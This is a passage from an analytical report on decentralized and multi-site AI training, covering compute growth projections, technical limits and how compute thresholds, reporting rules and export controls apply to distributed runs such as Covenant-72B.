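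A project that wants to control the whole process can also look for a donor. Marin, for example, got its computing power from the foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife Lori. Released weights and donated chips are both cheaper to use than pooled computers and have led to stronger models, but they depend on someone else choosing to provide them, whereas a decentralized run depends on finding enough contributors.

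## How large such training runs could become

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known training run by a company. To close that gap, developers would need methods that still work on much larger models, and enough machines to run them. Epoch AI examined both requirements in December 2025. It expects that bandwidth won't limit decentralized training anytime soon, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade.

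### How fast the gap could close

Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Frontier runs, the largest of their time, grew about 5 times a year and used roughly 1,000 times as much compute. If both trends continue, decentralized runs gain a factor of 20/5 = 4 on the frontier every year:

years to catch up = log 1,000 / log 4 ≈ 5.0

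Epoch AI gives five and a half years, perhaps because it used unrounded figures. The growth rate is also uncertain. A 600,000-fold increase works out to 20-fold a year over 4.4 years, but only 14-fold a year over five.

Small changes in either growth rate greatly change how many years decentralized runs would need to close a 1,000-fold gap, as the table shows. The range for frontier growth, 4- to 6-fold a year, is Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for language models.

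| Yearly growth of decentralized runs | Frontier grows 4× | Frontier grows 5× | Frontier grows 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 14× | 5.5 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 10× | 7.5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 7× | 12 | 21 | 45 |
| 5× | 31 | never | never |

Decentralized runs would not catch up with the frontier if their faster growth were only temporary. If they grew 20-fold a year for two more years and then only as fast as the frontier, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 60 and stay there.

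Recent growth has been much slower than 20 times a year. INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024 with 6 × 10²² FLOP, and Covenant AI published Covenant-72B in March 2026 with 4.8 × 10²³. That is an eightfold increase in 16 months, or slightly less than 5 times a year. No project is known to have completed a larger decentralized run since then. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter run from September 2026, but that run was a systems test on 62.4 billion tokens and used less than a fifth of the compute of Pluralis-8B. A run finishing in October 2026 would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the old trend, some 40 times as much as Covenant-72B. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, and a single well-funded project could change the growth rate.

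The frontier is harder to measure because outsiders have to estimate most of the figures. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed the training of xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which means the gap to Covenant-72B is still about 1,000-fold. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives one person's estimate of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, which would make the gap 2,700-fold. On either figure, the gap has not visibly narrowed since Epoch AI's analysis.

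Frontier growth could also slow. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies use much of their compute for experiments rather than for larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that the top companies may soon use a much larger share of the world's AI chips, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips was growing 2.3-fold a year. If frontier runs slowed to that rate and decentralized runs kept growing 5-fold a year, decentralized runs would still take about nine years to catch up.

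### Whether the methods would work

Epoch AI's case for larger runs starts from INTELLECT-1, which saved bandwidth in only two ways: its computers exchanged updates once every 100 steps and sent them as 8-bit numbers. Sending 4-bit numbers and only a quarter of the entries would allow a model 8 times as large. Since the training text should grow in proportion to the model, training the larger model would take 64 times as much compute.

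Overlapping the exchanges with training, as in Streaming DiLoCo, allows a further increase. INTELLECT-1's machines computed for 38 minutes per round and then exchanged data for 7. Suppose the model becomes n times larger:

- The transfer takes n times as long, or 7n minutes.
- The work in each round grows by n for the larger model and by about n^0.3 for the larger batches that suit it, so by n^1.3 in total.
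- The whole run needs n² times as much compute. To finish it in the same time, the organizers use n² times as much computing power, so each round's computation takes 38 × n^1.3 / n² = 38 / n^0.7 minutes.

The transfer adds no training time as long as 7n is no more than 38 / n^0.7, which holds up to n = (38/7)^(1/1.7), or about 2.7. Epoch AI cautiously rounds this down to a model twice as large, with four times the compute.

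Together, the two gains multiply to 256, which would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, still some 30 times less than Grok 4. But messages shrink only fourfold when they include the positions of their entries, so the result is closer to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's worked example doesn't reach the frontier, and Epoch AI's optimism depends on further savings. Covenant-72B has since achieved some, with each peer's update a fifth the size of INTELLECT-1's even though the model was seven times larger.

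#### Reasons for doubt

A frontier run needs many more machines, and adding replicas makes training less efficient. A run the size of Grok 4 would need more than 17,000 peers as powerful as those in Covenant-72B for three months, even with no loss of efficiency. Epoch AI's naive estimate is that 10,000 replicas would need six times the usual compute, and tests on small models suggest that the true figure could be higher. Cruz argues that adding complete replicas brings diminishing returns "beyond a couple dozen nodes", and sees no viable path to a decentralized frontier model that way. He is promoting a competing method, but no one has shown that he is wrong.

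Organizers could use fewer, larger replicas, but each would cost more. By the 16-byte rule, a replica with 1 trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes of memory, or about 90 B200 chips. Splitting the model among contributors avoids this, but nobody has used that method with outside contributors to train a model larger than 8.6 billion parameters on a substantial amount of text.

Bandwidth also limits who can take part. *Agora* estimates that a contributor to Pluralis-8B had to send and receive between 113 and 186 megabits per second in the worst case, depending on the number format. In simulations, averaging failed more often at 50 and 100 megabits per second than at 200, so Pluralis set the minimum at 200. The median home connection in the United States uploads at 68 megabits per second. Methods that work over the internet can therefore still exclude most homes connected to it, which makes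 machines harder to find.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, was more pessimistic in an earlier interview with Transformer. He considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model on ordinary computers because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Covenant-72B weakens this objection, though its peers used data center servers and the model was far from the frontier.

### Whether anyone could assemble the machines

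To judge how large a decentralized network could become, Epoch AI compared it with Folding@home, where people donated computing time, and Bitcoin, where they bought hardware to earn money.

#### Folding@home

At its peak, the protein-folding project reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Over 100 days, that would be

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 40 times the training compute of Covenant-72B and about 4% of Grok 4's. It is similar to what companies used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3.

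But Folding@home's computers never had to work together on one calculation. Training would leave much of this capacity idle while computers waited. Pluralis's public dashboard for Pluralis-8B showed its machines reaching 20.5% of their theoretical speed, compared with 40% for similar training in a data center. If Folding@home's figure is also a theoretical maximum, 20.5% of it would be about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using thousands of replicas could reduce the benefit of that compute several times further, perhaps to the equivalent of little more than Covenant-72B's training run.

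The estimate also assumes that volunteers keep up their peak effort for 100 days. That peak came in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people could help study the virus. A language model may not attract as many volunteers, especially when they can download a better one for free. However, gaming cards have become much faster since 2020, so the same number of volunteers would now provide more computing power.

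#### Bitcoin

Bitcoin miners compete to guess a number that satisfies a mathematical condition, and the network pays the winner in new coins. Epoch AI estimated what their equipment is worth:

- The mining company IREN put the cost of 1 exahash per second, or 10¹⁸ guesses per second, at $30 million. About $19 million of that was for chips and $11 million for sites and power supply.
- The whole network made about 943 exahashes per second.
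- Multiplying the two gives $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion.

For AI, that sum would pay for a site of about 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data center performs 3 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP per second, so 100 days of training would take 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

The miners' chips cannot train a model because they can do only the calculation that Bitcoin requires. The comparison is therefore about attracting money, and Bitcoin has several advantages. Anyone can check a winning guess almost instantly, while checking a contributor's training takes a lot of computation and is still incomplete. Miners can also work alone, so a slow connection hardly slows them down. They are paid in a currency with a large market, whereas a training network has to sell its model or persuade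 people to value its tokens.

Bitcoin mining sites and their power connections would be easier to reuse than the mining machines. At the efficiency IREN assumes, Bitcoin's network would draw about 14 gigawatts. But an owner who replaced mining machines with AI chips could rent the chips to any customer, so a decentralized project would have to bid against large AI companies.

#### How long growth could last

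From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as today's, and that their rapid growth could continue for three to six years. That period doesn't fit a growth rate of 20 times a year, at which runs would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. It would fit growth of 4 times a year, which is how fast decentralized runs were gaining on the frontier, so Epoch AI may have used that rate by mistake.

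Correcting the figure strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion. Even if a network attracted as much investment as Bitcoin and reached 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP within three years, frontier training runs would by then have grown to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the current trend. The network would reach its limit while still 16 times behind.

#### Idle chips

The world has plenty of AI chips outside its largest data centers. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, while the largest data centers each had about 300,000, or less than 2% of that total. Epoch AI also suggests that a significant fraction of the world's AI chips could be idle for long periods, but gives no measurement.

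According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Many of the other chips are already running chatbots or being used by smaller companies, and their owners can rent out spare hours. A decentralized project can use only chips that are free for long enough, have enough memory and bandwidth, and belong to someone willing to take part for what the project pays.

Outside contributors have added little computing power so far. On one day in May 2026, early in the Pluralis-8B run, the dashboard showed that Pluralis itself operated 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%. The contributors' share had a theoretical speed of 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of two or three H100 chips. The queue to join was empty. The contributors' share may have risen later as more machines came and went; *Agora* counts 669 arrivals and 607 departures over the whole run.

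Covenant AI's network is larger, but probably not as large as Epoch AI reported. Epoch AI put its effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 300 times slower than a frontier data center. The finished run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in about 91 days, an average of only 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Epoch AI's figure is close to the theoretical maximum speed of the chips in the network at 8-bit precision. If Epoch AI compared that maximum with the useful speed of a data center, the network was actually closer to 5,000 times slower.

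#### What money could change

The best argument against Epoch AI's pessimism is that organizers can pay for computing power instead of relying on spare chips or goodwill. At the rental prices used earlier, the updates that went into Covenant-72B cost about $1.8 million, and a run the size of Grok 4 would cost roughly $1.9 billion if it lost no efficiency. Governments and large investors can raise that much. But anyone with that much money could also rent or build a data center and avoid the efficiency losses, unless they had a reason to keep the machines apart, such as a shortage of power or a wish to avoid attention.

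A decentralized model also doesn't need as much compute as frontier models to be useful. Epoch AI expects that better algorithms and more efficient chips will keep decentralized models from trailing very far behind. These improvements make decentralized models better but don't necessarily close the gap with the leading companies, which benefit from them too.

### Large companies with several sites

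For companies that already own the chips, the obstacle is often electricity. Epoch AI worked out how a company could train one model with 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. The design puts 23 data centers next to gas power plants in the eastern half of the country that each have 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. One of these plants, in Maryland, runs only at times of peak demand, so it produces 2% of what it could over a year.

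Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of their theoretical speed, they could complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI assumes plain data parallelism, with an exchange after every step, and checks whether a fiber network could keep up:

- The example model has 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion per token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.
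- Batches of 1.1 billion tokens make about 1.8 million updates, so each has to take about 4.8 seconds.
- At 16 bits per parameter, an exchange moves about 1.15 petabits between neighboring sites. Links of 6 petabits per second need 190 milliseconds for that.
- The signal needs another 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km of fiber.

Each exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, which adds less than 5% to the training time even if the chips sit idle during it. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. This is a small expense compared with about $90 billion for building the data centers and another $150 billion for the servers.

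The design would need much less bandwidth with DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges. If the sites exchanged updates once every 100 steps and spread the transfer over the whole interval, 2.4 terabits per second would be enough, which is about 1% of the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. No one has tested how such infrequent exchanges would affect the quality of a model this large.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get the power. Several sites mean more permits, more complicated software and more links that can fail. A single campus can use any future training method, including one that needs constant communication. But utilities hesitate to invest in serving one enormous customer, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over 55 months. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to use one site for runs of up to about a gigawatt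 and several for runs of more than 10 gigawatts.

#### What companies do now

Companies disclose little about their training. Transformer reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, but not how many there were or how far apart they were. It also quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who infers from the actions of Microsoft and OpenAI that they have learned to train across sites. Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, according to Patel, and has said it wants to train models across distant regions.

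In April 2026, Douillard reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization over the same kind of network. In *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, Miller (2026) still described the use of idle chips across Google's data centers as research. *Di-PS*, another group's system for training across separate clusters, was up to 4.67 times as efficient as synchronous methods in a controlled test.

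According to Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, no data center is likely to have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A company that wants much more computing power than Colossus 2 has for a single training run before then would probably have to connect several sites.

### Why the largest companies may benefit most

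These methods work best under conditions that large companies can meet. A company with eight or 23 sites needs only one replica per site, so it largely avoids the loss of quality that thousands of home computers would cause. It trains larger models, which tend to lose less quality. It also controls its machines, so it does not have to check whether strangers are cheating.

The protection against hardware failures also becomes more valuable as the number of chips grows. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives the following simulated shares of useful time, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average:

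| Chips | Elastic data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Using eight learners increases useful computing by about a tenth at 150,000 chips and doubles it at 2.4 million. No decentralized project has anywhere near that many chips.

Google can also train on its own idle chips. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, Google made four times as many learners available for half of the computation. Training time fell by 38%, compared with 20% with data parallelism and a maximum possible reduction of 50%. Since the method can mix chip generations, a company can keep training on older chips instead of selling them to buyers who might contribute them to an open project.

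Saving bandwidth is mostly a convenience for a company that can afford its own fiber, but small groups could not train a large model together without it. The methods may therefore make the largest difference to what small groups can do, while the leading companies gain more computing power in absolute terms.

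## What compute-based rules assume, and what distributed training changes

Governments use compute thresholds to decide which AI developers must give them information and take safety measures. Some rules are based on the compute that went into a model, and others on the chips in one place. A developer who uses distributed training is still subject to the first kind of rule, although it becomes harder to enforce, and may fall outside the second kind altogether.

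### Why governments look at compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the standard case for compute governance. It argues that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI also needs, for four reasons:

- Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling and storage. Such a site needs permits and a large power supply, and it usually shows up on satellite images.
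- It is excludable. Two people can't use the same chip capacity at once, and the owner can cut a user off. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and in the 1970s the US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up how fast they are, but they have no comparable measure of talent.
- Its supply is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces.

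Sastry and colleagues also explain why governments might want to act before a model is finished. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model, so regulators can't hope to find every copy afterwards.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges that decentralized training could undermine detectability, which it affects more than the other three properties that make compute governable. The supply chain stays concentrated, because scattered chips still come from the same few factories, and officials can still count the chips if they know where they are. Excludability suffers somewhat, because someone who can't get a large cluster may be able to pool many small ones.

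### Counting a model's compute or counting chips

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set thresholds for a model's training compute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act, a comparable law for developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

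US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used both approaches. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each cluster, whatever they used it for. Section 4.2 defined such a cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", linked at more than 100 gigabits per second and capable in theory of 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

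The words "single datacenter" left a gap. A company with two data centers, each capable of 0.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second, would not have had to report either, even if a fast private cable joined them and their combined capacity was well above the threshold. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" more broadly, for any computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. A rule with that definition would have covered the pair.

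The gap mattered less for very large companies. In Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, the average site could in theory perform about 8 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so it would have counted as a large cluster by itself. A developer could also stay below the hardware threshold with a single site. At 30% of its theoretical speed, a cluster just under the limit completes about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 39 days. Its owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

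Spreading a training run over many sites does not get around a rule that counts a model's compute, because the total includes the operations performed at every site. It may even bring a developer under the rule sooner. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training with 10,000 replicas takes six times as much compute to reach the same quality. A model trained this way with 10²⁵ FLOP would be only about as good as one trained in a data center with 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

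Distributed training makes developers' reports harder to check. Officials who know what chips a cluster contains can work out how large a model it could train and compare that with what the developer reports. When the chips belong to many owners, no single inventory lists them all.

### Where Covenant-72B falls

Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The table compares it with each threshold as the law stands in October 2026.

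| Rule | Threshold | Status | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | In force | 4.8 times above |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | 21 times below |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force | About 210 times below |
| Executive Order 14110, models | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked | About 210 times below |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center | Revoked | About 110 times below |

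The last row adds up the theoretical speed of all active peers, as if they had been in one building. Even then, the order's reporting duty for clusters would not have applied. Covenant-72B fell outside most of these rules because it was small, and distributing its training made no legal difference.

That may not last. If the largest decentralized run keeps growing about 5-fold a year, as it did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028 and 10²⁶ in mid-2029. At the 20-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found for the longer period, it would pass both by the end of 2027.

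The EU's lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is only a guide. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. A very capable model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose, and a model above it does not count if, exceptionally, it can't perform a wide range of tasks well. The developers of Consilience 40B might be able to use this exception, because the model took 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train but did no better than guessing on the MMLU exam. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are below the threshold.

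### Detecting a run

The Covenant-72B training run was easy to find because the organizers of an open run have to tell strangers how to join. Its peers also registered on a public blockchain, which Lidin and colleagues later used to count them. The run's physical traces would have been harder to find. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 20 such servers draw about 200 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of what the 20,000-chip cluster needs. Covenant's newer chips draw more, but still far too little to stand out.

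Detection is therefore mainly a problem when developers want to hide. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the way criminals split up payments to avoid anti-money-laundering checks. For example, if cloud companies had to report customers who use 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could buy a quarter of that from each of four companies.

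Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, makes a similar point in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Under proposed "know your customer" rules, data centers would have to verify the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. Ball argues that if the threshold is published, an evader knows exactly how small to make each piece of a training run.

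Methods like DiLoCo make structuring practical because the pieces rarely have to exchange data. Cloud companies could share information with each other and look for the remaining traffic by comparing how much data their customers send and to which addresses. Kryś and colleagues point out that INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, and that a developer could vary the interval to hide the pattern.

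#### Why large runs are still hard to hide

Transformer gives reasons to worry less. Heim and Konstantin Pilz, another compute governance researcher, told it that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could train frontier models, even if the training were split across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing power. Someone who secretly built many sites would also have to connect them with large amounts of fiber, and the construction would be hard to miss.

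The argument about fiber has weakened since then. It holds for sites that exchange data at every step, but Covenant-72B's peers used ordinary internet lines. The argument about quantity is stronger. At the pace of Covenant-72B's peers, and with no loss of efficiency, a three-month run would need the following:

| Training compute | Peers with eight B200s | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP (Covenant-72B) | 17 | 135 |
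| 10²⁵ FLOP | 350 | 2,800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,500 | 28,000 |

A buyer of 28,000 advanced chips would probably attract attention, but 2,800 would be much easier to collect unnoticed. Transformer's reassurance is therefore more convincing for California's threshold than for the EU's. Rahman (2026) concludes from simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a well-funded developer could exceed both thresholds using only sites too small to fall under any proposed reporting rule.

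Epoch AI says that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier. If enforcement relies on large data centers, the rules can reach only models too large to train without one.

### Finding someone responsible

The EU's rules put the duties on a model's provider, normally whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market. Covenant-72B involved at least 70 contributors, a validator, a storage company and a blockchain, so there are several candidates for the role of provider.

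artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that when a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a law firm's note, adds that regulators will decide case by case. A website that hosts the files does not become the provider.

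On these criteria, Covenant AI is the most likely provider, because it directed the training run and published the model. The peers look more like suppliers of computing power. But the criteria for a consortium rely on contracts between its members, and strangers who register on a blockchain and run the required software may not have any with one another.

The position in California would be similar if a run like this passed 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 applies to developers who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Covenant AI clearly initiated the training, but it is less clear whether each peer also "trained" the model, having done only part of the work.

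According to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, these developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and send risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents to the state. These duties suit an organization with staff and a website. The law also protects certain employees who report problems, but contributors to a permissionless run are normally not employees.

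#### The open-source exemption

The EU doesn't require providers of open-source models to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on their models, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption applies only if the license lets everyone use, change and redistribute the model, as Covenant-72B's Apache License does. For the summary, Covenant AI may need to give more detail about its final mixture of training text than it has published.

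A provider loses the exemption by making money from the model, such as by charging for access or collecting users' personal data. The peers that trained Covenant-72B earned tokens, which may be compatible with the exemption because the signs of monetization listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu all concern what users pay or give up. Pluralis's plan would not be compatible, because users would pay for a model that nobody can download.

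The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a decentralized project that passed 10²⁵ FLOP would have to meet the same requirements as a large company. It would also have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or earlier if it could foresee doing so. This may be difficult for organizers who don't know how many contributors will join. They should still be able to measure the compute accurately enough, because the EU accepts estimates within 30% of the true value, and Covenant-72B's two possible token counts, 1.1 and 1.23 trillion, differ by only 12%.

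#### Models that change hands

Someone who modifies an existing model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Covenant-72B, that threshold would be 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 25 times what Covenant AI used for its own fine-tuning.

This rule fits poorly with Teutonic, the Bittensor competition in which each winner trained the previous winner's model further. Each of the 203 winners could have stayed below the one-third threshold even if their combined changes far exceeded it. The organizers who published the final model would still be obvious candidates for the role of provider, but if every winner had published anonymously, regulators would have had no one to contact.

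### Stopping a run

If one company trains a model at 23 sites, a government can end the run by ordering the company to stop. Having many sites only makes it harder to check that the company has obeyed.

Covenant-72B also had parties that a court could have ordered to stop, including Covenant AI and the company that stored the updates. But such an order might only have interrupted the training. Every peer had a copy of the current model, so a determined group could have continued with a new validator and different storage. The group would also have had to find a way to pay contributors, and some peers would probably have left rather than risk breaking the law.

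Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about a true peer-to-peer network, in which the machines coordinate among themselves and nobody is in charge. A government would then have no single party it could order to stop. No training protocol works this way yet, though some developers are aiming for it.

The concern also applies to running finished models. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but serving it to many users takes specialized chips, mostly in data centers, where governments can still intervene. A network that ran large models on scattered machines would weaken that control too. Such a network would be slow, as the delays in Pluralis-8B suggest, but some users might accept the slower speed.

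Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to order providers to recall models. Covenant AI could take down its own copy of Covenant-72B, but not the copies that others have downloaded. The same would be true if it had trained the model in a single data center and released the weights.

### Limiting who gains the capability

Compute thresholds rest partly on the assumption that few groups can afford to train a very capable model. Some developers of decentralized training want to make this possible for more groups. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes compute as a bottleneck that gives governments power over AI, and says that decentralized training "attacks this bottleneck directly". But the argument depends on dividing training into tasks that consumer hardware can handle, which the largest decentralized runs have not done.

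Kryś and colleagues expect AI capabilities to spread partly through decentralized training, better algorithms, more efficient chips and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They stress that the new training methods change how developers use compute without reducing how much they need. Large companies can adopt the same methods and still have far more chips. They therefore expect export controls and other restrictions on chips to remain relevant, at least for the foreseeable future.

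The cost of a large run supports them. At the rental prices used earlier for Covenant-72B, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $38 million and one of 10²⁶ about $375 million, even with no loss of efficiency. Pooling machines spreads this cost across many people but does not reduce it.

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad on balance, but suggest judging it by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do. By that standard, Covenant-72B adds very little risk as long as better open-weight models are available. That could change if decentralized runs came close to the frontier. If such runs stay well behind and defenses improve in time, Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene.

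Mueller makes a more radical objection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the strongest skeptical position in the literature. He regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control over computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic. But computers don't all matter equally. A 10²⁶ FLOP run takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, so governments don't need to watch every laptop to find one. Mueller's objection becomes stronger if dangerous models need much less compute than that, and whether they will depends more on algorithms than on where the chips are.

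### Cheaper algorithms and reinforcement learning

Ball gives three reasons why compute thresholds will lose their hold, and only one of them is decentralized training.

The first is efficiency. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks. Rahman cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 10²⁵ in just over two years. A model with that ability would then be below California's threshold, even if one company trained it in one building.

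Adjusting the threshold does not solve this. Compute also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more small companies over time. If lawmakers raise the threshold to exempt those companies, the rules miss even more of the capable models that efficient training makes possible.

Reinforcement learning creates a different problem. OpenAI's o1 models, which appeared in 2024, improved by learning to reason through reinforcement learning and by using more compute on each answer. A threshold that counts only pre-training misses both kinds of progress. Ball thought the first two o1 models would probably have fallen outside California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill aimed at the next generation of frontier models.

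For its systemic-risk threshold, the EU requires developers to count all the compute that contributed to a model's abilities, not just pre-training. This includes compute used to generate training data that they later discarded, so the rollouts that outside contributors generated in a run like INTELLECT-2 should count, even though the software discarded many of them. Compute that a finished model uses to answer users does not count, so a model that performs better when it uses more compute per answer can still stay below the threshold.

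Reinforcement learning could also make training harder to detect, because it is easier to spread over slow connections than pre-training is. Transformer gives this as the main reason its reassuring conclusion might not last. If companies put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, they might no longer need the huge sites and fiber links that make training visible. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that this was highly uncertain.

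When Ball wrote about decentralized training, he did not know whether a run could span data centers with different owners or different types of chips. Since then, groups of different owners have trained INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B together, and Google has mixed two types of its own chips in a test. Ball considered a frontier run on millions of personal devices unlikely, and nothing so far contradicts him.

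He accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get a few large companies to talk to the government, but not as a basis for lasting or costly duties. The EU's system partly meets his objections, because a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can present evidence that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can classify a model below that level as a systemic risk. The Commission could therefore impose the stricter duties on a decentralized project still well below the threshold, provided it knew about the model and could identify a provider.

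## Restricting access to computing power

Besides using thresholds to decide which developers to watch, governments can try to control who obtains AI chips and what the owners do with them. Most existing law on this is American, and the United States applies its licensing rules to advanced chips far beyond its borders. The table shows the status of five such measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it controls | Who must act | Legal status |
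|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sales of advanced chips to certain countries and companies | Exporters and resellers | In force in the US |
| Checks on cloud customers | Rental of computing power | Chip suppliers and data center operators | In force in the US for customers tied to China and other restricted countries |
| Chip registry with location checks | Who owns each chip and where it is | Chip makers, exporters and owners | US bill on exported chips close to passing, no general registry |
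| Time-limited chip licenses | Whether a chip keeps working | Chip makers, owners and a licensing authority | Proposal |
| Cluster registration | Groups of chips above a certain size | Owners of the chips | US reporting duty revoked in 2025, treaty proposed |

### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced AI chips. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) summarizes the rules that applied until November 2026. Exporters needed a license to ship these chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply any company headquartered in China or certain other countries, wherever it operated.

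The controls have alternately loosened and tightened. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s there, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

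Export controls apply to every sale, whether the chips end up in one building or in a hundred. In this respect, distributed training weakens them less than it weakens rules based on the size of a data center.

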